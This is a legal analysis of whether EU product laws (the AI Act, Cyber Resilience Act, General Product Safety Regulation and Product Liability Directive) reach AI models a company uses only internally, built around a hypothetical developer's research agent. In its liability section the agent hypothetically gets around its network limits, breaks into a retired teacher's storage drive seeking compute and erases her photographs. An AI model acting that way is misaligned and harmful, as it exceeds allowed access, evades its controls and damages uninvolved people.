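# The placing-on-the-market trigger and internal AI deployment in EU product law

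## What is placing on the market, and what is internal deployment?

In European Union law, placing on the market means supplying a product on the EU market for the first time. This first supply triggers the duties in most EU product safety laws. Internal deployment, a term from AI policy, means that a company builds an AI model or system and uses it only within its own organisation, without supplying it to anyone else.

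Developers of advanced AI now use new models in their own research before customers can buy them, and they could keep some in-house permanently. A model that nobody outside the company receives may never meet the placing-on-the-market trigger. Four EU laws could still be relevant to it. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, which are working applications that turn inputs into outputs, and general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable models on which companies build many different systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, also of 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 requires consumer products to be safe even where no more specific law covers them. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products.

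### The framework behind EU product law

European legislators first wrote product rules as long technical texts, sector by sector, and until 1986 the member states had to agree on them unanimously. The European Commission recounts this history in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), its handbook on these laws. In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the Court of Justice held that a country could keep out goods from another member state only if they failed essential requirements. In 1985 the Council of Ministers applied this principle to legislation. Product laws would set only the essential requirements, and European standards bodies would write the technical detail. A product that follows the standards is presumed to comply, but a manufacturer may sell one that doesn't if they prove compliance some other way.

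The New Legislative Framework, adopted in July 2008, turned this method into a common template of definitions, duties and checks. It has two founding acts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) contains directly binding rules on the bodies that test products and on the CE marking (the maker's sign that a product meets EU requirements). It originally also contained rules on market surveillance, in which public authorities check that products comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is the template.

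The Decision has no addressees, so no company can breach it. In its preamble, the legislators describe it as "a clear political commitment" on their part, and they can depart from it where a sector needs something different, if they justify doing so. Its definitions therefore bind a company only once legislators copy them into a particular law, and legislators can change the wording when they do. Small changes in wording can decide whether a law applies to AI that never leaves its maker.

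A third act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), replaced the 2008 rules on market surveillance in July 2021. It covers some 70 EU product laws and gives authorities better tools against non-compliant goods sold online.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both belong to this family. The Commission's page *New legislative framework* lists them among the 30 laws aligned with the Decision or based on it. The AI Act is the less typical of the two. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the lawyer Fabian Teichmann describes it as a hybrid that combines market regulation in the style of product safety law with protection of fundamental rights, and also places duties on the developers of underlying models.

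The Commission's list omits the other two laws, though they share some of its vocabulary. Article 1 of the General Product Safety Regulation, which Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, covers consumer products "placed or made available on the market". Product liability law applies after damage has occurred, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether a defect caused it. This law has no approval procedure or CE marking of its own, but the European Commission counts it as part of the wider system because the risk of having to pay damages gives producers a reason to follow the safety rules.

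Much of what follows relies on the Blue Guide, in which the Commission states that only the text of each law has legal force and that binding interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice. The law firm Noerr has complained that officials and others often use the guide without question, so that the notice that it is not binding can seem like a mere formality. Noerr also thinks that the Commission sometimes goes beyond interpretation, for instance on placing on the market in online trade. A court could disagree with the guide, but a company that ignores it takes a risk.

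### Supply, first supply and first use

Both 2008 acts define making available on the market as "any supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use" on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether the supply is paid or free. They define placing on the market as the first time a product is made available on that market.

A Polish manufacturer that sells a new electric bench saw to a German wholesaler places the saw on the market. When the wholesaler passes it on to a shop, and the shop to a carpenter, each makes the saw available again, but neither places it on the market a second time. According to the European Commission, a loan, lease or gift can also place a product on the market, and the product need not physically move. The Commission does require an offer or agreement between at least two natural or legal persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other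 right in a finished product.

Each saw is placed on the market individually. If stricter rules take effect in March, they apply to a saw that the manufacturer first sells in April, even if it sold an identical one in February under the old rules.

Putting into service is a different event, which the Commission's general account describes as the first use of a product in the EU by its end user for its intended purpose. In this example, that is the carpenter's first cut. Neither of the 2008 acts defines the term. Only some product laws use it, including those on machinery, lifts and medical devices, and its meaning varies between them. The AI Act has its own definition, which mentions own use.

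Suppose the manufacturer keeps one saw for its own workshop. No one else acquires any right in it. The European Commission therefore considers that a company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the particular law covers such products. Machinery law does, so the workshop saw must comply anyway. A law without such an extension would not apply to the saw while the maker keeps it. The Commission also considers that a maker does not place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing or merely holding finished goods in stock. Both situations have close parallels in AI development.

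The Commission writes that when an employer provides a product for its employees to use, the first use counts as putting it into service. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted that this guidance appears to conflict with the long-standing position on own use. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the guidance concerns putting into service and the position on own use concerns placing on the market. The workshop saw is never placed on the market, but a law that covers own use can apply its duties when the saw is first used. For example, the Commission says that products made for own use may have to be shown to comply when they are put into service, because they were not placed on the market earlier.

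### Why the trigger sits at market entry

EU product law began as trade law. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal for the Decision, *Common framework for the marketing of products* (2007), described the free movement of goods as "a central pillar of the single market". Both acts of 2008 rest on Article 95 of the treaty then in force, which allowed the EU to harmonise national laws to build the internal market. Under this kind of product law, producers meet one set of requirements, and in return member states give up the power to block their goods. A maker that never sells a machine gains nothing from this exchange, and its machine creates no trade barrier for the EU to remove.

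Market entry also gives the authorities a product and documents to check. The European Commission calls placing on the market "the most decisive point in time" for the application of these laws. By then the manufacturer must have designed the product to meet the essential requirements, assessed its risks and conformity, compiled the technical file, signed a declaration and put the CE marking on the product. An inspector who finds a dangerous saw in a shop can trace it back through the chain of sellers and ask for the file. Sales also produce contracts, invoices and customs records, whereas first use inside a company may leave no evidence that an outsider could date.

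Placing on the market happens at a single moment, which suits a saw better than software that keeps changing after release. The Commission therefore treats an update as a new product if it meets three conditions. The update must change the original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, it must alter the hazard or raise the level of risk, and someone must make the updated product available or, where the law in question extends that far, put it into service. So under a law triggered only by making products available on the market, even a drastic update does not create a new product if the software stays where it is. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that AI systems inside a company may change more continuously than those on sale, because no customer depends on a stable version.

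Another reason for the trigger is to protect people who bear a product's risks once it leaves its maker, but who had no part in building it and cannot easily inspect it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation inherited several assumptions from product law: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties begin at market entry.

In 2008, EU legislators left it to each product law to say whether it covered products made for the manufacturer's own use. Article 16(4) of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, since replaced by Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, required market surveillance to include such products wherever a particular law covered them. The 2008 regulation also listed health and safety at the workplace, alongside consumer protection, among the interests that products must respect. The framework has also shifted attention from first supply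 towards the whole life of a product, although authorities still judge a product against the legal requirements in force on the day it was first supplied.

### Internal deployment

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". "Making available" here means only that staff can access or use the system. In product law, the same phrase requires supply in the course of a commercial activity and, on the Commission's reading, a second person to receive the product.

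*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) widens the definition to cover models as well as systems, which is useful because the AI Act has separate rules for each. A model is the trained core, and a system is a model together with the tools, interface and permissions that let it do a job. Pistillo also observes that internal deployment can be a temporary stage before release or last for a model's whole life, and that the work may be in any department, from personnel to research.

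The line between development and deployment is harder to draw. Kwon and Casper consider a system internally deployed when it is functioning, performing tasks and producing value, though only for the organisation that made it. On that test, engineers are still developing a half-trained model when they run it through a set of exam questions, but they have deployed it once they rely on it to write the company's software. In practice, the two can overlap. Pistillo records that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, for both provisional use and evaluation, and that a growing number of staff used the model.

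Stix and colleagues point to the economics of research as a reason for a company to keep its best system to itself, even for a while. AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a system that can do part of their work speeds up the making of the next system, and a company that is ahead can use this to extend its lead. Keeping the system internal also makes it harder for rivals to study, since they cannot buy it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues therefore expected that a growing number of systems would be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as the systems were in use.

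There is plenty of evidence that AI companies use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and Pistillo finds signs of pre-release internal use for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and for GPT-5.5. These models do substantial work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

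Some of that work goes into the next generation of models. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop their successors, as Pistillo notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals in October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Permanent internal use is harder to document because nobody outside sees it, and all the models in Pistillo's examples reached the public. But a temporary internal stage is enough to raise the legal question, because under a law that applies from market entry, the duties start only when that stage ends.

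### The example developer

Suppose a company has its headquarters in California and an office in Dublin, which is a branch of the same company and not a subsidiary. For some time it has sold an older general-purpose model to customers across the EU. It has since trained a much stronger one using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps engineers use to measure training. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to belong to the most capable class, called models with systemic risk.

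The company has not released the stronger model or promised it to anyone. It has built the model into a research agent that reads and edits the company's code, designs experiments, starts training runs and reports the results. Only the company's staff may use the agent, in both Dublin and California. As Kwon and Casper describe for internal systems generally, the agent has wider permissions and fewer safeguards than anything the company would offer customers.

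If the law in question treats a model as a product at all, the company has placed the older model on the market under the 2008 definitions, because it supplies that model to customers in the course of business. It has not placed the agent or the stronger model on the market, because no other legal person has received either. If the Dublin office were a subsidiary, it would be a separate legal person, and a lawyer could at least argue that the parent supplies the agent to it.

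As things stand, the agent is most like the saw that the manufacturer keeps for its own workshop. When an engineer in Dublin first gives the agent a task, somebody in the EU is using it for its intended purpose, which looks like putting into service in the Commission's general sense. That has legal consequences only under a law that covers own use. The agent's code and experiments go into the company's next model, which the company will place on the market in the ordinary way while the agent stays inside the company.

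## Do the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation cover software that is never supplied to anyone?

The Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation do not cover software that is never supplied to anyone. Both apply to products supplied on the EU market and, unlike machinery law, they do not extend to own use. The example developer's research agent is therefore outside both. Cases are harder when internal software contributes to something customers receive, by running part of a service or writing a product's code.

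### The scope of the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies only to "products with digital elements made available on the market" whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network (Article 2(1)). The connection can be indirect. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), even an offline text editor meets this condition, because the computer it runs on can connect. The Act defines software as computer code, and a product with digital elements as a software or hardware product together with any "remote data processing solutions", which are roughly the maker's own software on distant servers that the product needs in order to work.

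The research agent is software that works over the company's network, but it is not supplied to anyone. The Act requires supply because it repeats the 2008 template's definitions of making available and placing on the market almost word for word. Its definition of manufacturer also depends on marketing, since it covers a person who develops a product and markets it under their own name or trademark. The company does not market the agent, so it is not the agent's manufacturer under the Act and does not have a manufacturer's duties for it.

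The Cyber Resilience Act imposes no new obligations when software is first used, such as when an engineer in Dublin gives the agent its first task. Article 3 does not include "putting into service" among its 51 definitions. Article 6 sets conditions for making a product available on the market, and the central duty in Article 13 applies "when placing a product with digital elements on the market".

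### Software made for the maker's own use

The articles of the Cyber Resilience Act do not expressly exclude software made for own use. The preamble mentions own use once, in recital 16, which provides that software a public administration develops or modifies exclusively for its own use should not count as made available on the market. A lawyer could argue from this that the legislators excused public bodies because they assumed that the Act covered private companies' internal software.

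The argument is weak because a recital guides interpretation but cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and Article 2 still requires supply. According to recital 15, the Act also applies to businesses only in relation to products made available on the market. The rest of recital 16 concerns public bodies that charge fees to cover their costs, so the recital is more likely meant to reassure authorities that they are not engaged in commerce.

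Commission officials reached the same result in the January 2026 version of their FAQs. They cite the Blue Guide on products made for own use and add in a footnote that the Cyber Resilience Act is not one of the laws that cover such products. Their example is close to the research agent: development and configuration tools that a manufacturer makes for itself are out of scope unless it places them on the market as separate products. The European Commission warns that the FAQs do not represent its official position, so they carry even less formal weight than the Blue Guide. But on this point they follow the wording of the Act, and it is hard to see on what basis a court would decide differently.

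### Unfinished software

Under Article 4(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act, member states may not block outside testing of unfinished software that does not comply with the Act, provided that the manufacturer makes it available only for as long as testing requires and marks it visibly as non-compliant. Recital 37 gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. Under the recital, the manufacturer should also assess the risks before release and meet the security requirements as far as possible.

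A public beta does reach the market, and Article 4(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act allows this for a limited time. Code that developers share for testing or review while they are still building a product has not reached the market, according to the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), because the manufacturing phase is not complete.

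The research agent is outside the Act because the company has not supplied it, however finished it may be, so the company does not need either rule. The company would struggle to describe the agent as unfinished anyway, because staff rely on it for real work. If the company gave the agent to a customer to install, it could not keep calling the agent a beta indefinitely.

### Online services and the servers behind an app

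The Commission adopted its guidance on 27 July 2026. According to a passage on online services quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product with digital elements for that reason alone. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that software counts as such a product only if users receive it, by download or otherwise, so that they can operate it on their side. The March draft was less clear because it mentioned remote access alongside downloading as a way of supplying software. Online services have their own security law, the 2022 NIS 2 directive, which covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

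The Cyber Resilience Act therefore does not cover the example developer's older model either if customers reach it only through a web browser, even though the company sells access to it across the EU. The same reasoning weakens the argument about subsidiaries. Even if the Dublin office were a separate company and a court accepted that its parent supplied the agent to it, an agent that ran on servers in California, with the Dublin staff merely logging in, would still not be a product with digital elements.

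Software that a manufacturer runs only on its own servers can fall under the Cyber Resilience Act if it supports an app the manufacturer supplies, because the Act treats remote data processing as part of the product it serves. This applies if the processing takes place at a distance, the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The function need not be central. In the March draft, the European Commission gives file synchronisation and configuration as examples, and says the servers may be on the manufacturer's own premises.

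If the developer offers a desktop app that sends each question to the older model, the app is a product with digital elements, and the software that runs the model is very probably part of that product, even though no customer receives a copy of the model.

This is the best argument that the Act can reach an internal system. Suppose the company adds a button to the app for difficult questions and sends those questions to the stronger model, which it has never announced. The button does not work without the model, so the software that runs the model meets the definition. But customers now receive the model's answers, so the company is no longer using it only internally. The Act still applies to a product that the company supplies, and that product includes software in the company's own data centre.

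A system that the product reaches only through another system is harder to classify. The March draft gives the example of a bank that offers customers an app. When a customer requests a transfer, the app contacts a programming interface that the bank has built. The interface checks the customer's identity with the account system and passes the request to the ledger, which records the transaction. The Commission treats the interface as part of the product but excludes the account system and the ledger because, in its view, they neither interact directly with the app nor support one of its functions.

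The Commission's reading is difficult to reconcile with the Act, because the customer cannot make a transfer without a ledger and the definition does not mention direct interaction. A court could read the definition more broadly, so that it covered an internal AI agent that approved each transfer. On the Commission's reading, the agent would be an external dependency, and the Act's security requirements would not apply to it. The bank would still have to assess the danger that a compromised agent posed to the app and protect the app against it, for instance by verifying the agent's responses.

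The example developer's research agent does not qualify under either reading, because the desktop app would work as usual without it. The draft also excludes remote analysis of usage data for future product development, since the customer's product does not depend on it. The agent's work on the next model is even further removed from what the app needs.

### The sold product and the tool that made it

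The agent also edits the company's code, and some of that code may end up in the app. Article 13 requires manufacturers to design, develop and produce a product in line with the Act's essential security requirements, and to take their risk assessment into account from planning through maintenance. Read broadly, these duties could cover anything that shapes the product during development, including an AI agent that writes its code.

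These duties concern the product, however. Suppose the saw manufacturer uses its workshop saw to build tables for sale. If the saw cuts a leg badly, the table may be unsafe, and the manufacturer is responsible for the table, but the saw does not become part of it. Similarly, code that the agent writes becomes part of the app, and the company must make sure it is secure, just as it must for code written by a person. The agent is not a component of the app, because the company does not build it into anything it ships.

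The Commission's guidance supports this distinction. Under the March draft, remote data processing does not include the automated pipelines that companies use to test, assemble and release code, or their personnel and customer-relations systems. Orrick reports that the adopted version has the same exclusion. Under Recital 11, the requirements for remote processing do not extend to the security of a manufacturer's networks and information systems as a whole.

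The boundary is less settled for updates. Orrick lists the infrastructure for distributing security updates among the excluded internal systems, while the security consultancy Schutzwerk, in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), counts an update service run by the manufacturer as part of the product. The draft supports both readings, since it lists receiving updates as a product function but excludes the distribution of security updates to edge locations (servers placed close to users). One way to reconcile them is to include the service that the app contacts and exclude the infrastructure that delivers updates to that service. The Act would then cover an agent that answers the app's requests for patches but not one that writes the patches.

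The distinction limits what an authority could demand. The authority could examine whether the app is secure and ask for the risk assessment, in which a careful manufacturer would consider the risk that an AI agent inserts a flaw. But if the app complies, the Act gives the authority no evident basis for requiring the company to test the agent before staff use it or to narrow the agent's permissions. The Act also would not apply if the agent deleted the company's research data or broke into another firm's servers, unless this also affected a product. If the company sells its next model only through a browser, the Act will not cover that model, no matter how much of it the agent built.

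### Duties since September 2026 and from December 2027

The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, any actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and any severe incidents that affect the security of those products. According to Lewis Silkin, the first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For an incident, it is due within a month after the 72-hour notification.

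The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess each product's security risks, meet the essential requirements, complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE marking. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Products placed on the market before that date come under these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty has no such exception and already applies to the example developer's app.

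The Act's reporting duty probably comes closest to covering the internal agent. Under the EU definition, an incident affects a product's security if it could weaken the product's protection of data or functions, even if it begins inside the company. If an attacker took control of the research agent and used it to plant a back door in the app, the company would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Schutzwerk explains that awareness begins once an initial assessment has established the facts with reasonable certainty. If the attacker only copied the agent's experimental results, the company would have nothing to report under the Act.

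### The General Product Safety Regulation

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, defines a product more narrowly than the Cyber Resilience Act in one respect: it requires a link to consumers. Article 3 covers any item that someone supplies or makes available, paid or free, including "in the context of providing a service". The item must be intended for consumers, or they must be likely to use it under reasonably foreseeable conditions. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession.

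Even if a court accepted that software is an "item", the research agent would not meet this definition, for two reasons. The company supplies it to nobody, and its users are engineers doing their jobs, not consumers. Use by consumers is not reasonably foreseeable either, because the company restricts access to staff. If the company licensed the agent to a few drug manufacturers in the EU and they installed it on their own computers, it would place the agent on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the agent would still not be a consumer product.

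The best contrary argument relies on the phrase about services, since AI companies mostly sell services. A hotel that leaves a hairdryer in each room makes a product available to its guests in the context of providing a service. The washing machine in the hotel's basement also contributes to the service, but no guest uses it. An internal agent that helps engineers improve a consumer chatbot is like the washing machine. If the company let consumers send requests directly to the agent, the agent would have users outside the company and would look more like the hairdryer. The dispute would then be over whether online access counts as making an item available.

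Selling a product that contains code written by an internal AI agent does not bring the agent itself under the General Product Safety Regulation, just as it does not bring it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Both laws can still apply to the product. Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies the main parts of the General Product Safety Regulation to risks that the Act does not cover, where no other EU product law sets specific safety requirements for the product. The European Commission therefore advises that a consumer product may have to meet both the Act's cybersecurity rules and the Regulation's safety rules. Suppose the company also sold consumers a connected lamp, and code written by the research agent let it overheat. The company would have to make the lamp safe and might have to recall it, but neither law would stop its engineers from continuing to use the agent.

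## Can a person harmed by AI that was never sold claim under the Product Liability Directive?

A private person harmed by AI that its maker never sold can probably claim under the Product Liability Directive if the maker first used the AI in the EU and in the course of business. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation, the Directive also applies to products that go into use without reaching the market. The Directive covers only products first supplied or used from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied this rule to software.

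### The two triggers and the defence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. Under Article 2(1), it applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the old directive of 1985 covers only products first supplied before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first supplied on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the date to 8 December.

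Article 4(1) expressly counts software as a product. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software counts whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. The research agent is therefore a product under the Directive even though the Dublin staff only log in to it.

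The Directive takes its definitions of making available and placing on the market from the 2008 template, so the company has not placed the agent on the market. It may, however, have put the agent into service, which Article 4(9) defines as the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed the product on the market before. The definition of manufacturer in Article 4(10) includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use".

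The saw manufacturer therefore puts its workshop saw into service with the first cut. If the blade later shatters because of a defect and injures a visitor, the visitor can claim against the manufacturer as if a carpenter had bought the saw.

Article 11(1)(a) gives the company, as manufacturer, a defence if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Article 10 requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not mention either trigger. The company could argue that the claimant must also prove a trigger, because Article 2 makes it a condition for applying the Directive. That reading would leave the defence with little purpose.

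The burden of proof matters because the company holds the records of an internal tool's first use. Under Article 9, once a claimant has made the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this presumption.

### First use and supply for first use

The AI Act also has a definition of putting into service, in Article 3(11), but its wording is different.

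| Element | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "first use" | "supply" for first use |
| Object | "a product", including software | "an AI system" |
| User | Not specified | The deployer, or the supplier itself ("for own use") |
| Place | "in the Union" | "in the Union" |
| Business context | "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | Not mentioned | "for its intended purpose" |
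| Earlier supply | Nobody has placed the product on the market | Not mentioned |

The difference between use and supply matters most for internal AI. Pistillo notes that the AI Act does not define "supply", so a lawyer applying the Act to internal AI must first explain how a company can supply something to itself. This problem does not arise under the Directive, where it is enough that an engineer uses the agent.

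The Directive mentions own use in its definition of manufacturer, whereas the AI Act mentions it in its definition of putting into service. The Directive is narrower in that it requires a commercial activity. Under the Directive, a product cannot be put into service once it has been placed on the market. But if a company uses a product internally and later sells it, both triggers may apply, on different dates. The injured person normally has ten years to sue from the placing on the market or putting into service, but Article 17 does not specify which date counts when a product has both.

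### *Veedfald* and *O'Byrne*

The 1985 directive had one trigger, putting a product into circulation, and a producer who proved that he had not done this was not liable. The directive did not define "put into circulation", so the Court of Justice had to decide what it meant for products that stayed with their maker.

*Veedfald* (2001), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, concerned a fluid that was never sold. In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at Skejby hospital in Denmark. Staff flushed the kidney with the fluid to prepare it for the transplant, but the fluid was defective and an artery became blocked, making the kidney useless. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the district of Århus owned both hospitals. The district argued that it had made the fluid for "strictly internal use" and that it had never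 left the "sphere of control" of the dispensary and the doctors.

The Court rejected this defence. Producers are generally liable without fault, so the Court interpreted the exceptions strictly. It considered this exception to be mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer had caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. The exception also covered private use and uses that the producer did not intend, for example before manufacture was complete. The hospital's use of the fluid fitted none of these descriptions. A patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated, so it made no difference whether the hospital had made the fluid itself or bought it. The district was not exempt on the ground that taxpayers had paid for the operation either, because making the fluid was still an economic activity.

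*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006), usually called *O'Byrne*, concerned when the ten-year period for product liability claims starts. A child in the United Kingdom suffered severe injury after a vaccination in November 1992. His lawyers first sued the English distributor, a wholly owned subsidiary of the French producer, and sued the producer itself only in October 2002. The producer replied that the ten-year period had expired. That depended on whether the period had started when the producer transferred the vaccine to its subsidiary or when the subsidiary sold it.

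The Court held that a producer puts a product into circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public. A transfer to a closely connected company might not count if that company was in fact involved in manufacturing. National courts had to examine the companies' actual relationship, and neither their separate legal personality nor an invoice between them was decisive.

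*O'Byrne* and *Veedfald* are compatible because they concern different provisions. In *Veedfald*, where nobody had marketed the fluid, the Court was interpreting an exception to liability, which it read narrowly. *O'Byrne* was about a time limit, which the Court called neutral and interpreted by objective criteria for the sake of legal certainty. Read alone, *O'Byrne* would exclude every internal product, because such a product never enters a marketing process.

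### What carries over to the new Directive

The new Directive replaces "put into circulation" with two defined events. The independent European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) concludes that the result in *Veedfald* carries over into the new definitions of "putting into service" and "manufacturer". This conclusion is supported by Recital 26, which gives the example of products made for a publicly financed service.

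The *O'Byrne* test may still help courts decide when a company placed a product on the market. It cannot define putting into service, which applies only to a product that nobody has placed on the market. The Court's reasoning about subsidiaries could carry over, but it would make little difference to the example developer. Even if the Dublin office were a separate company, the Directive would apply. If the parent supplied the agent to it in the course of business, the parent would have placed the agent on the market. If the two companies were so closely linked that the transfer did not count as placing the agent on the market, its first task in Dublin would have put it into service.

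The European Law Institute infers from *Veedfald* that a company that builds its own program to provide a service can be liable as the program's manufacturer, even though the Directive does not cover services as such. One of its examples is a social media platform that develops its own system for choosing which posts people see. It contrasts this with a 2011 case in which a French hospital used a defective heated mattress during surgery but was not liable as a producer, because another company had made the mattress. Similarly, if the example developer rented a rival's agent for its research, it would be only a user, and a claim under the Directive would have to be against the rival.

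The Institute warns that the Court might not extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely interwoven with a service. This concern matters less for the research agent, which does not serve anyone outside the company. The Institute also suggests that whether the victim was directly exposed to the software's risk may matter. Veedfald was a patient, and the hospital had prepared the fluid for operations like his, whereas someone harmed by an escaped research agent would be a stranger to the company.

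The company could argue that putting into service requires serving an outsider. The definition includes the words "whether in return for payment or free of charge", which make most sense if someone else receives a benefit, and recital 26 refers to a "mode of supply". But Article 4(10) does not limit own use to services for others, and Article 5 gives the right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage. Recital 26 also names machinery as a product that can go into use without being placed on the market, and a factory machine may serve only its owner. The claimant has the stronger argument, though the Court of Justice will have to settle the point.

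### An agent that deletes private data

Suppose the company finishes a new version of the research agent in January 2027, and an engineer in Dublin gives it its first task. In March the agent gets around the limits on its network access. While looking for more computing power, it breaks into a retired teacher's home storage drive in Lyon and erases the only copies of her family photographs.

The agent is a product because it is software. Recital 13 excludes mere information and source code, so the company might argue that its model is excluded because it is only a file of numbers. But the teacher's loss came from a running program, and the same recital recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

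The first use took place when the engineer in Dublin assigned the task. A person in the EU used the agent for work in the EU, and the Directive treats software as a product however its users reach it, so the company would be unconvincing if it argued that the use happened in California because its servers are there. It does not matter that the company never wanted the agent to enter the teacher's drive, because the agent was already in service by March, and under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

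Her case would be much weaker if only the staff in California had used the agent. She would have to argue that the break-in was itself the agent's first use in the EU, although nobody there was using it. The company would also have a better defence if the agent had escaped during testing, before the staff relied on it. *Veedfald* excluded unintended uses of products that were not fully manufactured, and a court could apply the same idea to the new trigger. Recital 49 excuses a manufacturer if another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. The escape alone would not meet that condition, because an AI agent is not a person in law. The recital would be more likely to apply if a thief had stolen an unfinished agent and released it.

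The date of first use also affects which directive applies. If the staff in Dublin had started using the same version in November 2026, the claim would fall under the 1985 directive, which covers death, personal injury and damage to property but does not mention data. The company could not rely on that earlier date if it had substantially modified the agent since then, because under recital 40 a substantial change through an update or continuous learning counts as a new putting into service when the change is made.

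The company used the agent in its business, which probably counts as commercial activity. Pistillo points out that the Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, while the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation expressly includes use in a trader's own business. The word "providing" helps the company, but it fits poorly with a Directive that covers products made for own use. The agent's use in research does not help the company either, since Article 2 has no exception for research.

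The damage qualifies under Article 6 because the agent destroyed data that the teacher did not use for professional purposes. She could recover the cost of having a specialist restore the photographs. If she could restore them from a backup for free, she might have no material loss to claim. Compensation for the sentimental value of photographs that nobody can recover depends on national law. If the agent had only copied the photographs, she would have no claim under the Directive for destroyed data, though data protection law might help her.

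The teacher can claim compensation because she is a natural person. She must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but Article 10 eases this burden where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. She would probably have only one company to sue. When a foreign manufacturer sells a product in the EU, an injured person may also be able to sue the importer, but an agent that stays inside one company has no importer.

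If the agent had wiped the customer database of a bakery company next door, the company would have no claim under the Directive, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons and Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes. A self-employed baker is a natural person, but could not claim for lost business records, or even for files used both for work and privately. A company can claim only on the basis of an injured person's right, either by taking over that right, as an insurer might after paying the teacher for her loss, or by acting on the injured person's behalf.

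The bakery could still sue under national law, for instance by proving that the developer was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make evidence easier to obtain and fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

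## Have other EU product laws covered things that makers build for their own use?

EU laws on machinery, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres and medical devices cover products that makers build for their own use, even though the Blue Guide does not treat such products as placed on the market. The Commission does not extend these rules to private people who occasionally make something for themselves outside any business.

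### Machinery

A firm that builds a machine for its own factory has the same duties as one that builds it for sale. The EU Machinery Directive's (*Directive 2006/42/EC*, 2006) definition of a manufacturer includes someone who designs or builds machinery "for his own use" (Article 2(i)). Under Article 5, the manufacturer must complete all the usual steps, from the technical file to the CE marking, before putting the machine into service.

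Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex IV lists more dangerous types, including hand-fed circular saws for wood, and the workshop saw is probably one of these. The manufacturer may still rely on its own checks if it built the saw to official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, even though it will never sell the saw, it must have a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) examine the design or approve the firm's quality system.

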